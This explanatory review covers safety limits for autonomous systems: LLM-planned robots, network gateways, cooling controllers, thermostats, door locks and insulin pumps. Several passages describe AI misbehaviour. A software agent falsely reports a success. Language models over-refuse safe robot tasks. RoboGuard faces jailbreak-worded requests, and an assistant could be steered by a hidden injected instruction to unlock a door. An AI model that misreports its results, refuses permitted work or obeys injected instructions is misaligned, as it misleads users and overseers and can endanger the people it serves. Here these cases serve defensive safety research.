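*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that used 53 robots to collect training data in four buildings over seven months. A vision model described what each robot saw, and a language model proposed tasks. The language model then checked each proposal against a list of written rules, which the researchers call a robot constitution.

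The list begins with a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics that ranks protecting the robot above obeying people. More specific rules forbid tasks involving people or animals, touching sharp or electrical objects, and lifting anything heavier than a book. A ban on sharp objects is easy to apply because the model doesn't have to judge why someone wants the scissors, but it also rules out cutting paper. That is a minor limitation for a robot collecting data, which can choose another task, but a major one for someone who bought a robot to help in the kitchen.

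The researchers checked the filter on 259 proposed tasks. They judged 31 unsuitable, meaning either unsafe or impossible for the robot.

| Tasks | Accepted by the filter | Rejected by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 228 suitable | 200 | 28 |
| 31 unsuitable | 14 | 17 |

Filtering raised the share of suitable tasks from 88% to 93%, but the filter still accepted 45% of the unsuitable tasks and rejected 12% of the suitable ones. All 14 unsuitable tasks it accepted were meant for human operators to perform by remote control, and the operators turned them down.

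The filter did better when the danger was obvious. Ahn and colleagues staged scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and instructed the language model to propose unsafe tasks. The filter rejected 34 of 36 unsuitable proposals and kept all 13 suitable ones. A high score on blatant cases may therefore be a poor guide to how a filter handles ordinary requests.

The filter also works from a text description of the scene, so if the vision model overlooks a knife, the filter won't apply the rule about sharp objects. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not follow the rules in its prompt, so they added conventional protections. The robots paused if the force on a joint passed a threshold, and each had a physical stop button. A person had to keep every robot in sight unless barriers enclosed the workspace. One person typically supervised three to five mobile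 robots.

### Rules turned into constraints for the current scene

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, replaces the final judgement by a language model with a formal check. It works in four steps:

1. A designer writes general rules, such as not harming people, and lists the actions the robot can take.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of the places it can reach and the objects and people near them.
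3. A second language model, which does not see the user's request, works out what each rule forbids on the current map. It writes the answer in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen always, never or eventually.
4. Conventional software checks the planner's proposed steps against these constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software replaces it with a plan that complies.

Suppose a person is standing in region 2 and the robot must not drive there. The second model can write this as

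G ¬goto(region 2)

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". A plan to visit region 1 and then region 2 fails at its second step. The software needs no understanding of people or injuries to detect that.

RoboGuard's constraints change with the map. In one physical test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped it from driving into them.

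The second model does not see the requests because people sometimes word them to get a model past its own refusals. When Ravichandran and colleagues tested requests worded this way in simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that were carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. They then tried 35 harmful requests on a physical wheeled robot, all of which worked without RoboGuard and none with it.

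RoboGuard did not block any safe tasks, but the researchers tested only ten kinds. A guard that refused a quarter of safe requests would still allow ten independent ones in a row about 6% of the time. The tasks were also easy to tell apart from harmful ones, since they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. The tests don't show whether RoboGuard would allow a safe task that resembles a harmful one, such as slicing bread with a kitchen knife.

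Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. The proof doesn't show that the second model wrote the right constraints, and the remaining failures came from errors in them. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the share of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The map can also be wrong, and if it omits a person, the model writes no constraint for them.

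### A layer that keeps watching

A task can also become unsafe after the robot has started it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate governance layer that supervises the whole task. The planner can request only listed skills, such as grasping or navigation, and each skill has a record of its risks, required permissions and ways to undo it.

If the planner requests to fetch an object from a shared workspace, the layer first checks whether the robot may use the grasping skill there. It may then approve the request but reduce the force and speed. While the arm moves, a watcher component monitors for violations, and if a person comes too close, the layer pauses the arm. It can also retry a failed step, return the robot to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. If the layer fails, the robot stops. Simplex uses an independent check to keep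 a machine's motion safe, and this design extends that idea to managing the machine's permissions.

Qin and colleagues compared six designs, with 1,000 simulated trials in each test. No physical robot took part.

| Design | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Violations detected during a task | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
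| Fixed rules before each task | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style guardrail | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The governance layer was no better than the two filters at stopping unauthorised actions before they began. Its advantage came from what it did after they had begun. The comparison exaggerates that advantage because Qin and colleagues recreated only the checks that AutoRT and RoboGuard make before a task. The real AutoRT robots also had force limits and human supervisors, and RoboGuard updates its constraints as the map changes.

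None of the designs rejected an authorised request. The simulation had a clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions, and Qin and colleagues expect false rejections where the boundary is less clear. A home robot would first have to work out whether the person in the next room is the patient, and it could get that wrong.

The detection rate also depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Software decided at random whether the watcher detected each violation, with a probability of 30, 50, 70 or 90% depending on the environment. These probabilities average 60%, so the 61.3% detection rate mostly reflects the researchers' assumption. The watcher detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it ignored people in three of the four environments.

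That may also explain why the watcher missed 38.7% of violations when the table shows unsafe continuation in only 22.2%. If the table's measure left out people who came close where the watcher was ignoring them, that would roughly account for most of the gap. So 38.7% is the more cautious estimate of what got past the layer.

Qin and colleagues then varied the watcher's sensitivity, which is its chance of noticing a violation:

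| Sensitivity | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 0% |

They describe a trade-off between detection and continuation, but both improve as sensitivity rises, so on these numbers everyone should choose the maximum. The drawback of a sensitive watcher is false alarms, which the table omits. A watcher that checked once a second and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of checks would interrupt the robot about 3.6 times an hour.

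A real monitor would also have to recognise danger quickly. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests vision-language models as monitors of household robots and proposes a two-part detector intended to balance speed against accuracy. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre for every second the detector takes. A slow monitor can detect that an errand has become inappropriate, but the robot still needs motion limits that act quickly enough to avoid hitting anyone.

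The governance layer depends on the planner requesting skills by name. Some learned policies turn camera images directly into movements, without producing a request such as "hand over the bottle". Qin and colleagues say such a system would instead need limits on its movements, such as its speed or workspace. Those limits would bring back the original problem, because they would be the same for the patient and the child.

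### Why a risk score is a poor permission

If a designer combines several checks into one risk score, the robot may act even when it fails one of them. Suppose a wrong recipient adds 0.5, a forbidden object adds 0.3 and missing approval adds 0.2, and the robot stops if the total reaches 0.4. It will then run an errand without approval if nothing else is wrong.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 solves this, but then any single warning stops the robot and the score works as a checklist. Zabolotnii (2026) proves in *Trust Is Not a Score* that if each warning is either on or off and can occur alone, a score and a checklist agree in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Zabolotnii recommends blocking an action whenever a mandatory check fails or gives no answer, however good the other results are.

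In a test on artificial cases for AI coding agents, a weighted score using one set of published example weights let through 56 of 63 actions it should have blocked. A checklist also let through 35 of 79 faulty actions in a later set of cases, written by another company's model, because it had no check for those problems. A score tuned to match the checklist did no better.

For the tablets, the robot should therefore stop if it cannot identify the recipient. If the same rule applied to a cushion, the robot would refuse needlessly every time the camera had a poor view, so a designer should require identification only for objects that could do serious harm.

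### Do limits make a robot less useful?

Limits may even make a system more useful. In a business-software test in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, the restricted system finished 23 of 25 tasks, while the unrestricted one finished 17. The paper attributes the difference mainly to feedback. When the restricted system made an invalid request, it received a precise error message and could correct itself. The unrestricted one got generic errors, and it sometimes kept retrying or reported a success that had not happened.

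The unrestricted system made two unsafe changes, both to the wrong record. The user had permission to make that kind of change and the request was in the right format, so the software's other checks accepted it. The restricted system can ask which record the user means and request confirmation. A robot choosing between two similar medicine bottles could do the same.

The experiment is too small to settle the question, even for software. If both systems were equally capable and the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

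There are also good reasons why the result might not carry over to robots. Business software can reject an invalid request before anything changes, so trying again does little harm. A robot may discover the problem while it is holding a full cup, and it may drop the cup if the attempt fails. Software can also look up a record by its exact number, while a robot has to identify people and objects from imperfect images. A question that an office worker can answer with one click may require a robot's owner to walk to another room.

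The evidence from robots is less encouraging. AutoRT's filter rejected 12% of suitable tasks. Alt also tested scenes that offered a safe way to finish the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. When controlling the robot step by step, the two GPT models declined or asked a question in 84% of these trials. Claude Fable 5.2 found a safe way to finish in 53%, the highest share of the six models.

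Precise feedback could still help. If a guard only blocks the robot from delivering the tablets, the planner may give up or try the same thing again. If the guard also reports that the recipient is a child, and that the robot may return the bottle to its cabinet or call an adult, the planner can choose one of those actions instead. Researchers could test this by giving a physical robot the same errands with no guard, with a guard that only refuses, and with one that explains its refusals, then counting the unsafe actions and completed errands in each case.

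## What may a gateway, a home device or a building controller change on its own?

Gateways, thermostats and building controllers mostly act by changing settings, such as how much data a device may send, how far a valve opens or how warm a room should be. A person can usually change a setting back, so these machines' mistakes are often easier to correct than a robot's. But one bad setting on a gateway can affect every device connected to it and may go unnoticed for hours.

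*Autonomy in Check* describes a network-defence design that limits what a gateway can do on its own. In one example, a hospital ward's patient alarms may share a network with routine readings. If the planner mistakes a burst of alarms for an attack and slows it down, the alarms arrive late. The planner therefore cannot change any network setting itself. It must send one of six permitted requests, each with a fixed impact score, to a runtime monitor called the governor.

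| Request | Impact score | What the planner has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Watch traffic | 0 | Which traffic, and for how long |
| Ask an operator | 0 | The reason, a suggested action and its urgency |
| Return to an earlier approved state | 1 | Which approval to go back to |
| Slow traffic | 2 | Which traffic, one of several preset rates, and for how long |
| Send traffic for heavier inspection | 3 | Which traffic, where to send it, and a time limit |
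| Isolate non-critical devices | 4 | Which devices, and for how long |

### One request, from planner to network

Imagine that an attacker has taken over a room thermometer on the ward and is using it to flood the network. A request to slow it down would go through these steps:

1. Small programs in the gateway's operating system count the traffic from each device. Every 100 milliseconds, another program combines these counts with recent decisions and a score for how uncertain the measurements are.
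2. The planner asks to limit the thermometer to a preset rate for 30 seconds.
3. The governor makes five checks and rejects the request if any of them fails.
4. If the request passes, the governor issues a signed receipt. This contains the time, the action, a digital fingerprint of the data behind the decision, and a code computed with a secret key.
5. A separate program, the only one with permission to change the network's settings, verifies the receipt. It applies the new rate and adds the receipt to a permanent log.

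The five checks cover different mistakes:

- **Format:** the request is on the list and its values are valid.
- **Protected traffic:** the request does not restrict alarms, unless a written policy allows it.
- **Capacity:** the change leaves at least 6.4 kilobits per second free for alarms, twice their normal rate.
- **Cooldown:** at least 500 milliseconds have passed since the last approved change to the same traffic.
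- **Proportion:** the impact score is not too high for the apparent threat.

When a request fails, the governor returns the reason and sometimes a milder alternative. The program that applies the changes can only choose among settings that engineers installed beforehand, so it cannot create a new rule even if it is faulty.

The receipt may protect less than it seems to. According to the paper, only the governor holds the secret key. But this type of code, an HMAC, is verified with the same key that creates it, so the program that verifies receipts must either have the key or have the governor check them. An attacker who took over a program that had the key could forge receipts.

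The check on proportion uses a formula. The highest permitted impact score is

max(1, 4 × s × c)

where s is the severity of the threat and c is a confidence factor. The factor is 1 while uncertainty is 0.5 or less, then falls steadily to 0 as uncertainty rises to 1. If severity also runs from 0 to 1, a threat of 0.6 with little uncertainty gives a limit of 2.4. The planner may slow the thermometer but not send its traffic for heavier inspection. If uncertainty rises to 0.6, c falls to 0.8 and the limit to 1.92, so the planner can no longer slow the thermometer either.

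This prevents drastic action on poor evidence, but an attacker could exploit it. Isolating a device has an impact score of 4, which the formula permits only at maximum severity and with uncertainty no higher than 0.5. In one test, the researchers blocked reports from two of the three devices that were sending alarms, and uncertainty rose to 0.6. They count this as a success because the uncertainty score responded to the manipulation. But at 0.6, the governor would block isolation no matter how severe the attack was. The planner could still refer the decision to an operator, if one is available.

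### What the gateway test showed

The researchers ran the governor on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, connected to three radio devices. The devices sent alarm messages ten times a second and routine data once a second. One of the planners was a small version of the language model Llama 3.1, which ran on a separate computer with a graphics card. The test shows that a Raspberry Pi can check a language model's requests, but not that it can run the model.

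During half an hour without any attack, the language model produced 473 outputs:

| Result | Outputs |
|---|---|
| No action proposed | 422 |
| Rejected for format | 19 |
| Rejected for restricting protected traffic | 5 |
| Rejected as disproportionate | 14 |
| Accepted | 13 |

The governor rejected 38 of the 51 proposals. Half of the rejected proposals were malformed, such as a request to slow traffic to a rate of zero. Most of the 422 outputs without a proposal were prose or badly structured text that the software treated as "do nothing". A more capable model might make far fewer of these mistakes. Of the 32 proposals in a valid format, the governor still blocked 19, including five that would have restricted alarm traffic.

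The run does not show how many of those 19 rejections were needless. There was no attack to stop, so refusing a defensive action did little harm. During the attack tests, the governor accepted 48% of the language model's proposals and 86.9% of those from a simpler, rule-based planner. The paper does not sort the rejected proposals into harmful and useful ones, so these percentages don't measure either kind of error.

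To test the cooldown, the researchers sent 300 requests for changes at twice the permitted rate, and the governor blocked 149. About half should be blocked, because with a request every 250 milliseconds and a cooldown of 500, every second request comes too early. The cooldown therefore works as designed, but an attacker could still force up to two changes a second. A longer cooldown would reduce that number but also delay justified changes. The researchers did not test other values for the cooldown or the capacity reserve, so the best settings are unknown.

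In every test, the governor made 99% of its decisions in less than 130 microseconds. A newly approved setting took full effect after an average of 2.6 milliseconds, during which about 1.3 kilobytes of hostile traffic got through. The planner produced only 473 outputs in 30 minutes, or about one every four seconds, so a faster governor would barely shorten the response to an attack.

The governor barely affected how regularly alarms arrived. With the governor and the rule-based planner, 99% of the intervals between alarm messages were no more than 7.3 milliseconds too long, compared with 7.0 milliseconds without the governor. No messages were lost in either case. These runs also involved no attack, so they show that the governor does not delay alarms but not whether it protects them. The three devices never produced enough traffic to trigger the capacity check. On a real ward, which has many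 more devices, that check might cause most of the refusals.

A fixed list of actions also prevents a gateway from adapting to anything its designers left out. *Gateway Controller with Deep Sensing* (Rahmani and Firouzi, 2020) instead proposes a gateway that writes short programs to connect unfamiliar devices and can change its own behaviour in the process. The paper restricts the programming language so the gateway can find a suitable program quickly. The same restriction could improve safety if the language had no command that affects a protected device. But a reviewer would have to consider every combination of commands, which is much harder than checking six requests.

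### Cooling systems that people can take back

Building controllers have more field evidence, and Google's data centres are the best-known case. From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports cooling savings of around 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a later critique faulted this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

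According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), Google let software change cooling settings directly because operators found that carrying out the software's recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes, the software, which ran in the cloud, took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings that it had little confidence in or that broke the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

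The local check matters because the planner runs in the cloud. If the planner sends a bad instruction, equipment on site can still refuse it. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the ordinary on-site rules, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Unlike a drone that has lost its link, a data centre can keep working when its learned controller stops, only with higher electricity bills.

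Google reported energy savings of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later, compared with past performance. The company had deliberately restricted the software to a narrow range of settings, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this traded some savings for safety. The gap between the advisory system's 40% saving and direct control's 30% can't establish how much the narrower range reduced savings, because the figures come from different systems and dates, and probably from different baselines.

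*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a more rigorous test of a similar system at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The software and a conventional controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. Over three months at each site, the software used about 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

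At one site, the software controlled 12 settings, each within a fixed range, such as 40 to 52°F (4 to 11°C) for the chillers. There were 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The software could always obey the limits on actions by discarding any setting outside them. It could only predict whether the readings would stay within their limits, because the water temperature also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

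To allow for bad predictions, the system used ten neural networks and kept a larger margin when their predictions varied more. It added the standard deviation of the predictions to their average and checked the sum against the limit. For example, if the water temperature limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F, a standard deviation of 0.3°F gives a sum of 44.8°F, and the software accepts the setting. A standard deviation of 0.8°F gives 45.3°F, and the software rejects it. If the predictions varied less, the software could therefore choose from more settings under the same limit.

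The conventional controller took over automatically if the software broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable action. The researchers and Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system, could also switch the software off. After a manual shutdown, the software stayed off until Trane switched it back on by hand.

Chillers also could not turn on or off more than once every two hours, whereas the network gateway had to wait only half a second. A mistake about how many chillers to run could therefore last two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers used hand-written rules for that decision and left faster decisions to the model.

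### What tight limits cost in a building

Facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they had never needed to write down all these limits in mathematical form. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, so no action satisfied all of them and the software had to give up control.

Other limits were too strict. Luo and colleagues found several cases in which the limits stopped the learned controller from taking actions it would have chosen, even though the conventional controller took those same actions. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. Comparing a new controller with the old one is an easy way to find needless restrictions, because years of normal operation provide some evidence that an action is acceptable. The comparison doesn't help with actions that the old controller never tried, which may include the most valuable ones.

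The choice of sensor can also make a limit too strict. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main pipe, where a limit of 45°F applied. The learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still deliver 45°F water there. Applying the 45°F limit to the chiller's setting would have produced 43°F water and wasted energy. This solution relies on the main pipe's thermometer being accurate. If it read 2°F too low, the building would get warmer water than its managers intended, and no alarm would go off.

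Luo and colleagues do not report how much energy the overly tight limits wasted, but their method could measure it. An operator could alternate between narrow and wide ranges of settings from day to day and compare energy use and complaints at similar temperatures.

### Newer field tests

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from Luo and colleagues as coming from two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. More recent trials have added to this evidence, but most are small.

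*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites 2025 work on a controller that learned from past records instead of experimenting on the equipment. The work reported energy savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a real building over a two-month cooling season. The learned controller kept indoor temperatures 68% closer to target than the best rule-based one without using more energy. In simulation, the same controller had used 29% more energy than an ideal conventional planner, so how well it appears to perform depends heavily on what it is compared with.

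There has been much less testing in occupied homes. When Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues wrote *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), they knew of only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed trials of reinforcement learning in homes. They tested two heat pump controllers in one Indiana house, for a month each. One planned with a model that engineers had tuned, and the other learned more of its behaviour from data.

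| Measure | Engineered controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved compared with a constant setting | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4 to 30.9% | 2.6 to 38.3% |
| Reports of discomfort | None reported | 3 |
| Estimated work to set up in another house | 9 days | 6 days |

The intervals overlap so much that the test can't show which controller saves more. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, so some of its saving may have come from providing less heat. One complaint came soon after it started, while it was adapting to the house, and the other two came midway through the month. A higher minimum temperature during the first weeks might have prevented the early complaint but reduced the savings.

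*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed recent design for a building gateway, a small computer that recommends positions for the cooling valves in a hotel. Since 19 September 2026 it has run on 104 units in shadow mode, where it logs its recommendations but does not yet control the valves. The researchers say they have not shown any improvement in energy use or comfort so far.

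Their design limits the rate of change as well as the range. The software may move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so opening it from 20% to 80% takes about half an hour. This limit protects the building from a sudden mistake but also slows the response when a conference room fills up. A separate rule makes the valve hold its position between changes, and learning cannot alter either rule.

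A unit can leave shadow mode after at least five hours if the software predicts that fewer than 40% of its decisions will break the rules for acceptable operation, or if an operator approves. It returns to shadow mode automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. Both thresholds seem lenient, but they may reflect how poorly the existing controller performs. In a simulation based on one unit's records, conditions were outside the comfort target 57.4% of the time under the old controller and 42.3% under the learned one. Operators would do better to require each unit to improve on its own record than to apply the same percentage to every room.

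Shadow mode is a safe way to find some mistakes. It has already shown that the software opens and closes one type of valve too abruptly, because its training did not include that type. But Ali and colleagues cannot observe how a room would have responded to a recommendation that nobody carried out. To see how rooms respond, they need a trial in which the software controls real valves, with the ordinary controller ready to take over.

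### Thermostats and the people who override them

Home thermostats leave the final decision to whoever is in the room, and people often make it themselves. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,385 California households to receive a free smart thermostat or keep their old one, then tracked their energy use for 18 months. The new thermostats could follow a schedule and be controlled from a phone.

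Engineering estimates predicted that the thermostats would cut electricity use by 1.3% and gas use by 4%. Electricity use fell by only 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.7%, but neither change was statistically significant. Households overrode their scheduled temperatures about 1.7 times a day, or roughly 900 times per home over 18 months, usually with a setting that used more energy.

Many of these overrides probably did not come from distrust of the machine, because people were overriding schedules they could set themselves. A schedule cannot allow for a day off work, a sick child or guests. Households that chose efficient settings saved about as much energy as predicted. Brandon and colleagues warn that the settings may not have caused the savings, since those households may have differed in other ways. The study tested thermostats that follow a schedule, not ones that learn a household's habits.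 A learning thermostat might need fewer corrections, but it could also learn from overrides to use more energy.

An override can correct the machine's error, as when someone who is cold turns up the heat, so not every override should count as a failure. Removing the option to override would make the energy figures look better but leave the person cold. Designers can instead limit the waste by making each override expire when the next scheduled period begins.

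### When a utility changes the temperature

Some electricity companies pay households to let them adjust thermostats when demand is high. These demand response schemes give the company limited authority over a device in someone else's home. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) reports on a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour event. The pilot still reduced peak demand by 27 to 31%.

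Shorter events keep more people in the scheme, but covering the same period then takes more homes. If 1,000 homes each save 1 kilowatt and 30% have dropped out by the end of eight hours, the company still saves 700 kilowatts in the last hour. It would need three groups of about 780 homes, more than twice as many in total, to guarantee the same 700 kilowatts with events of up to three hours and 10% dropping out. A company with few participants may therefore prefer long events, even though more people dislike them.

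Discomfort is the most obvious reason for overriding, and it does not affect everyone equally. People who already keep their homes cool in winter to save energy may barely be able to bear it when the company lowers the temperature further. Others may turn the heating up before an expected event, which protects their comfort but undermines the scheme. A limit only on the size of the change allows the same drop in a home at 17°C as in one at 22°C. Letting households also set a minimum temperature would protect people who are already saving energy.

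Users of ecobee thermostats can set part of this limit with a slider that controls how many degrees the thermostat may change. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) found that 13.6% of 112,983 households had joined a demand response scheme, although such schemes are not available everywhere. About 80% of users accepted a change of 2°F (1.1°C) or more. *CityLearn v2* (2024) simulated a change of that size and found that electricity use during demand response events fell by about 17% on average, even though occupants could override the change every hour.

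Participants can often lose their payment if they override, according to *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025). This penalty discourages casual overrides, but it is hardest on people who need the money. Banning overrides could easily backfire by discouraging people from joining. Suppose 13.6% of households join a scheme and 30% of them override, so that about 9.5% of all households contribute. If a ban pushed enrolment below 9.5%, the scheme would save less energy even if every participant complied.

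Companies also need to stagger the end of each event. If every heater restarts in the same minute, the surge can create a new peak in demand, much as solar inverters that disconnect together can disturb the grid.

### Locks, ovens and voice assistants

A thermostat mistake usually develops slowly enough for someone to notice. An unlocked front door or a hot oven leaves less time, so assistants commonly have less authority over locks and ovens. Many will lock a door for anyone who asks but require a spoken PIN or an authenticated phone to unlock it. Many connected ovens and dryers accept a remote start only after someone has enabled it on the appliance, which gives that person a chance to check what is inside. Opening the appliance door often cancels the permission. The rules differ between manufacturers and can change with a software update.

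These rules assume that locking a door or switching something off is the safe choice. It usually is, but locking a door can shut a child outside in winter, and switching off a freezer ruins the food.

Where the check happens matters more when an assistant plans with a language model. An older assistant unlocks the door when it recognises a specific command. A newer one might unlock it as one step in a vaguer request, such as getting the house ready for guests, or because it read a message in which a stranger had hidden an instruction to open the door. A filter on the owner's words would miss both cases. A lock that requires a PIN for every command to open would stop both, provided that the assistant does not store the PIN and cannot enter it by itself.

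## What do automated insulin pumps show about limits that are too tight?

An overcautious limit on a building controller mostly wastes energy, but one on an insulin pump can harm the person wearing it. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and over years it damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

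In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm estimates where the level is heading, and a pump changes the dose. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World's First and Only Tubeless AID* describes an algorithm that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so nobody could approve each change, especially while asleep. The algorithm runs on the pump or a nearby phone, so it does not need an internet connection.

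Most commercial systems are hybrids. They adjust the steady background dose, called basal insulin, but the user announces meals so the pump can give a larger dose, called a bolus.

An overdose is hard to reverse because the pump cannot take insulin back, and each dose keeps working for several hours. Suppose one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the basal rate is one unit an hour. If the pump wrongly gives two extra units when glucose is 150 mg/dL, the level will fall towards 50, well below the usual lower limit of 70. The pump could withhold two units by stopping for two hours, but that would take effect too late, so the person would need sugar and might be asleep.

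### The limits on a pump

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | One large overdose after a bad reading or a mistyped number | Very high glucose takes longer to correct |
| Glucose target | A small error turning into a dangerous low | Average glucose stays higher |
| Suspension at low glucose | More insulin when glucose is low or falling towards it | Glucose rises needlessly if the prediction was wrong |
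| Meals announced by the user | A large dose based on a guess that someone is eating | Glucose soars after a forgotten meal |
| Preset rate when data are missing | Doses based on old or faulty readings | Automatic correction stops |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. The system aimed for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL and adjusted only basal insulin. *Current Diabetes Technology* explains that it could suspend insulin up to 30 minutes before a predicted low. Users had to calibrate the sensor by entering a finger-prick reading every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them.

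Medtronic's systems handle missing data in two stages. The pump first switches to a fixed insulin rate called Safe Basal. If the user does not fix the problem in time with a fingerstick blood test, the pump leaves automatic mode and returns to the rates programmed for manual use.

### What automation achieved in a six-month trial

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested a different hybrid, Tandem's Control-IQ, which can give correction boluses by itself and has a separate safety module to prevent low glucose. The trial randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to use either Control-IQ or a glucose sensor with a pump they controlled themselves. The main measure was time in range, the share of time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

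| Measure over 26 weeks | Control-IQ (112 people) | Comparison group (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (before the trial) | 71% (61%) | 59% (59%) |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |
| All reported adverse events | 17 | 2 |

After adjustment, the difference in time in range was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. The difference was largest at night, when people are least able to correct their own glucose. Automation also reduced the time people spent with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) by about 13 minutes a day.

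Thirteen of the 17 adverse events were cases of high glucose or ketosis short of ketoacidosis, and failed infusion sets, the tubing and needle that carry insulin into the body, caused almost all of them. When a set fails, insulin may not reach the body even if the algorithm calculates the right dose. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump inflated the gap between the groups. Their ketone measurements fit that explanation, since readings above 1.0 mmol/L occurred on 0.07% of days with Control-IQ and 0.15% of days without it.

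A software fault was more clearly a problem with the system itself. In some cases it stopped insulin delivery for up to several hours or caused a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. The researchers suspended automatic control for 33 people, typically for two weeks, while they prepared an update. Nobody suffered serious harm, partly because people could still control the pumps manually.

The trial may slightly overstate the benefit of automation, because most participants already used pumps and sensors, and the comparison group's pumps could not suspend insulin before a predicted low, as some newer pumps can. But *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven randomised trials, found a similar gain of 11.75 percentage points and no significant change in daytime lows.

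### Why people abandoned the first commercial system

Control-IQ users in the trial spent a median of 90% of their time in automatic mode. Cari Berget, a diabetes nurse, and her colleagues found much lower use among 92 young people who started the 670G in 2017 and 2018. According to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019), automatic mode was on 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% at six months. By then 28 people had stopped using it, and 21 of them had also given up the glucose sensor.

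Those 21 lost the sensor's warnings as well as the automatic dosing. The pump's requirements may have led some of them to stop using the sensor, but Berget suspects that the sensor itself was often the main obstacle. If so, looser rules for the pump would have kept fewer of them on automatic dosing.

In *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation* (Messer, Berget and colleagues, 2020), those who had quit rated calibration, the number of alarms and the time needed to keep the system working as the worst problems. People with poorer glucose control at the start, who had most to gain from the system, were also more likely to quit. For each extra percentage point of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, the odds of quitting were 2.7 times higher.

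Adults also stopped using automatic mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using it within three months, and 33% (26 people) were not using it at one year. Of those 26, 16 blamed the sensor and only three feared low glucose. If the limits had been too loose, fear of low glucose should have been a more common reason.

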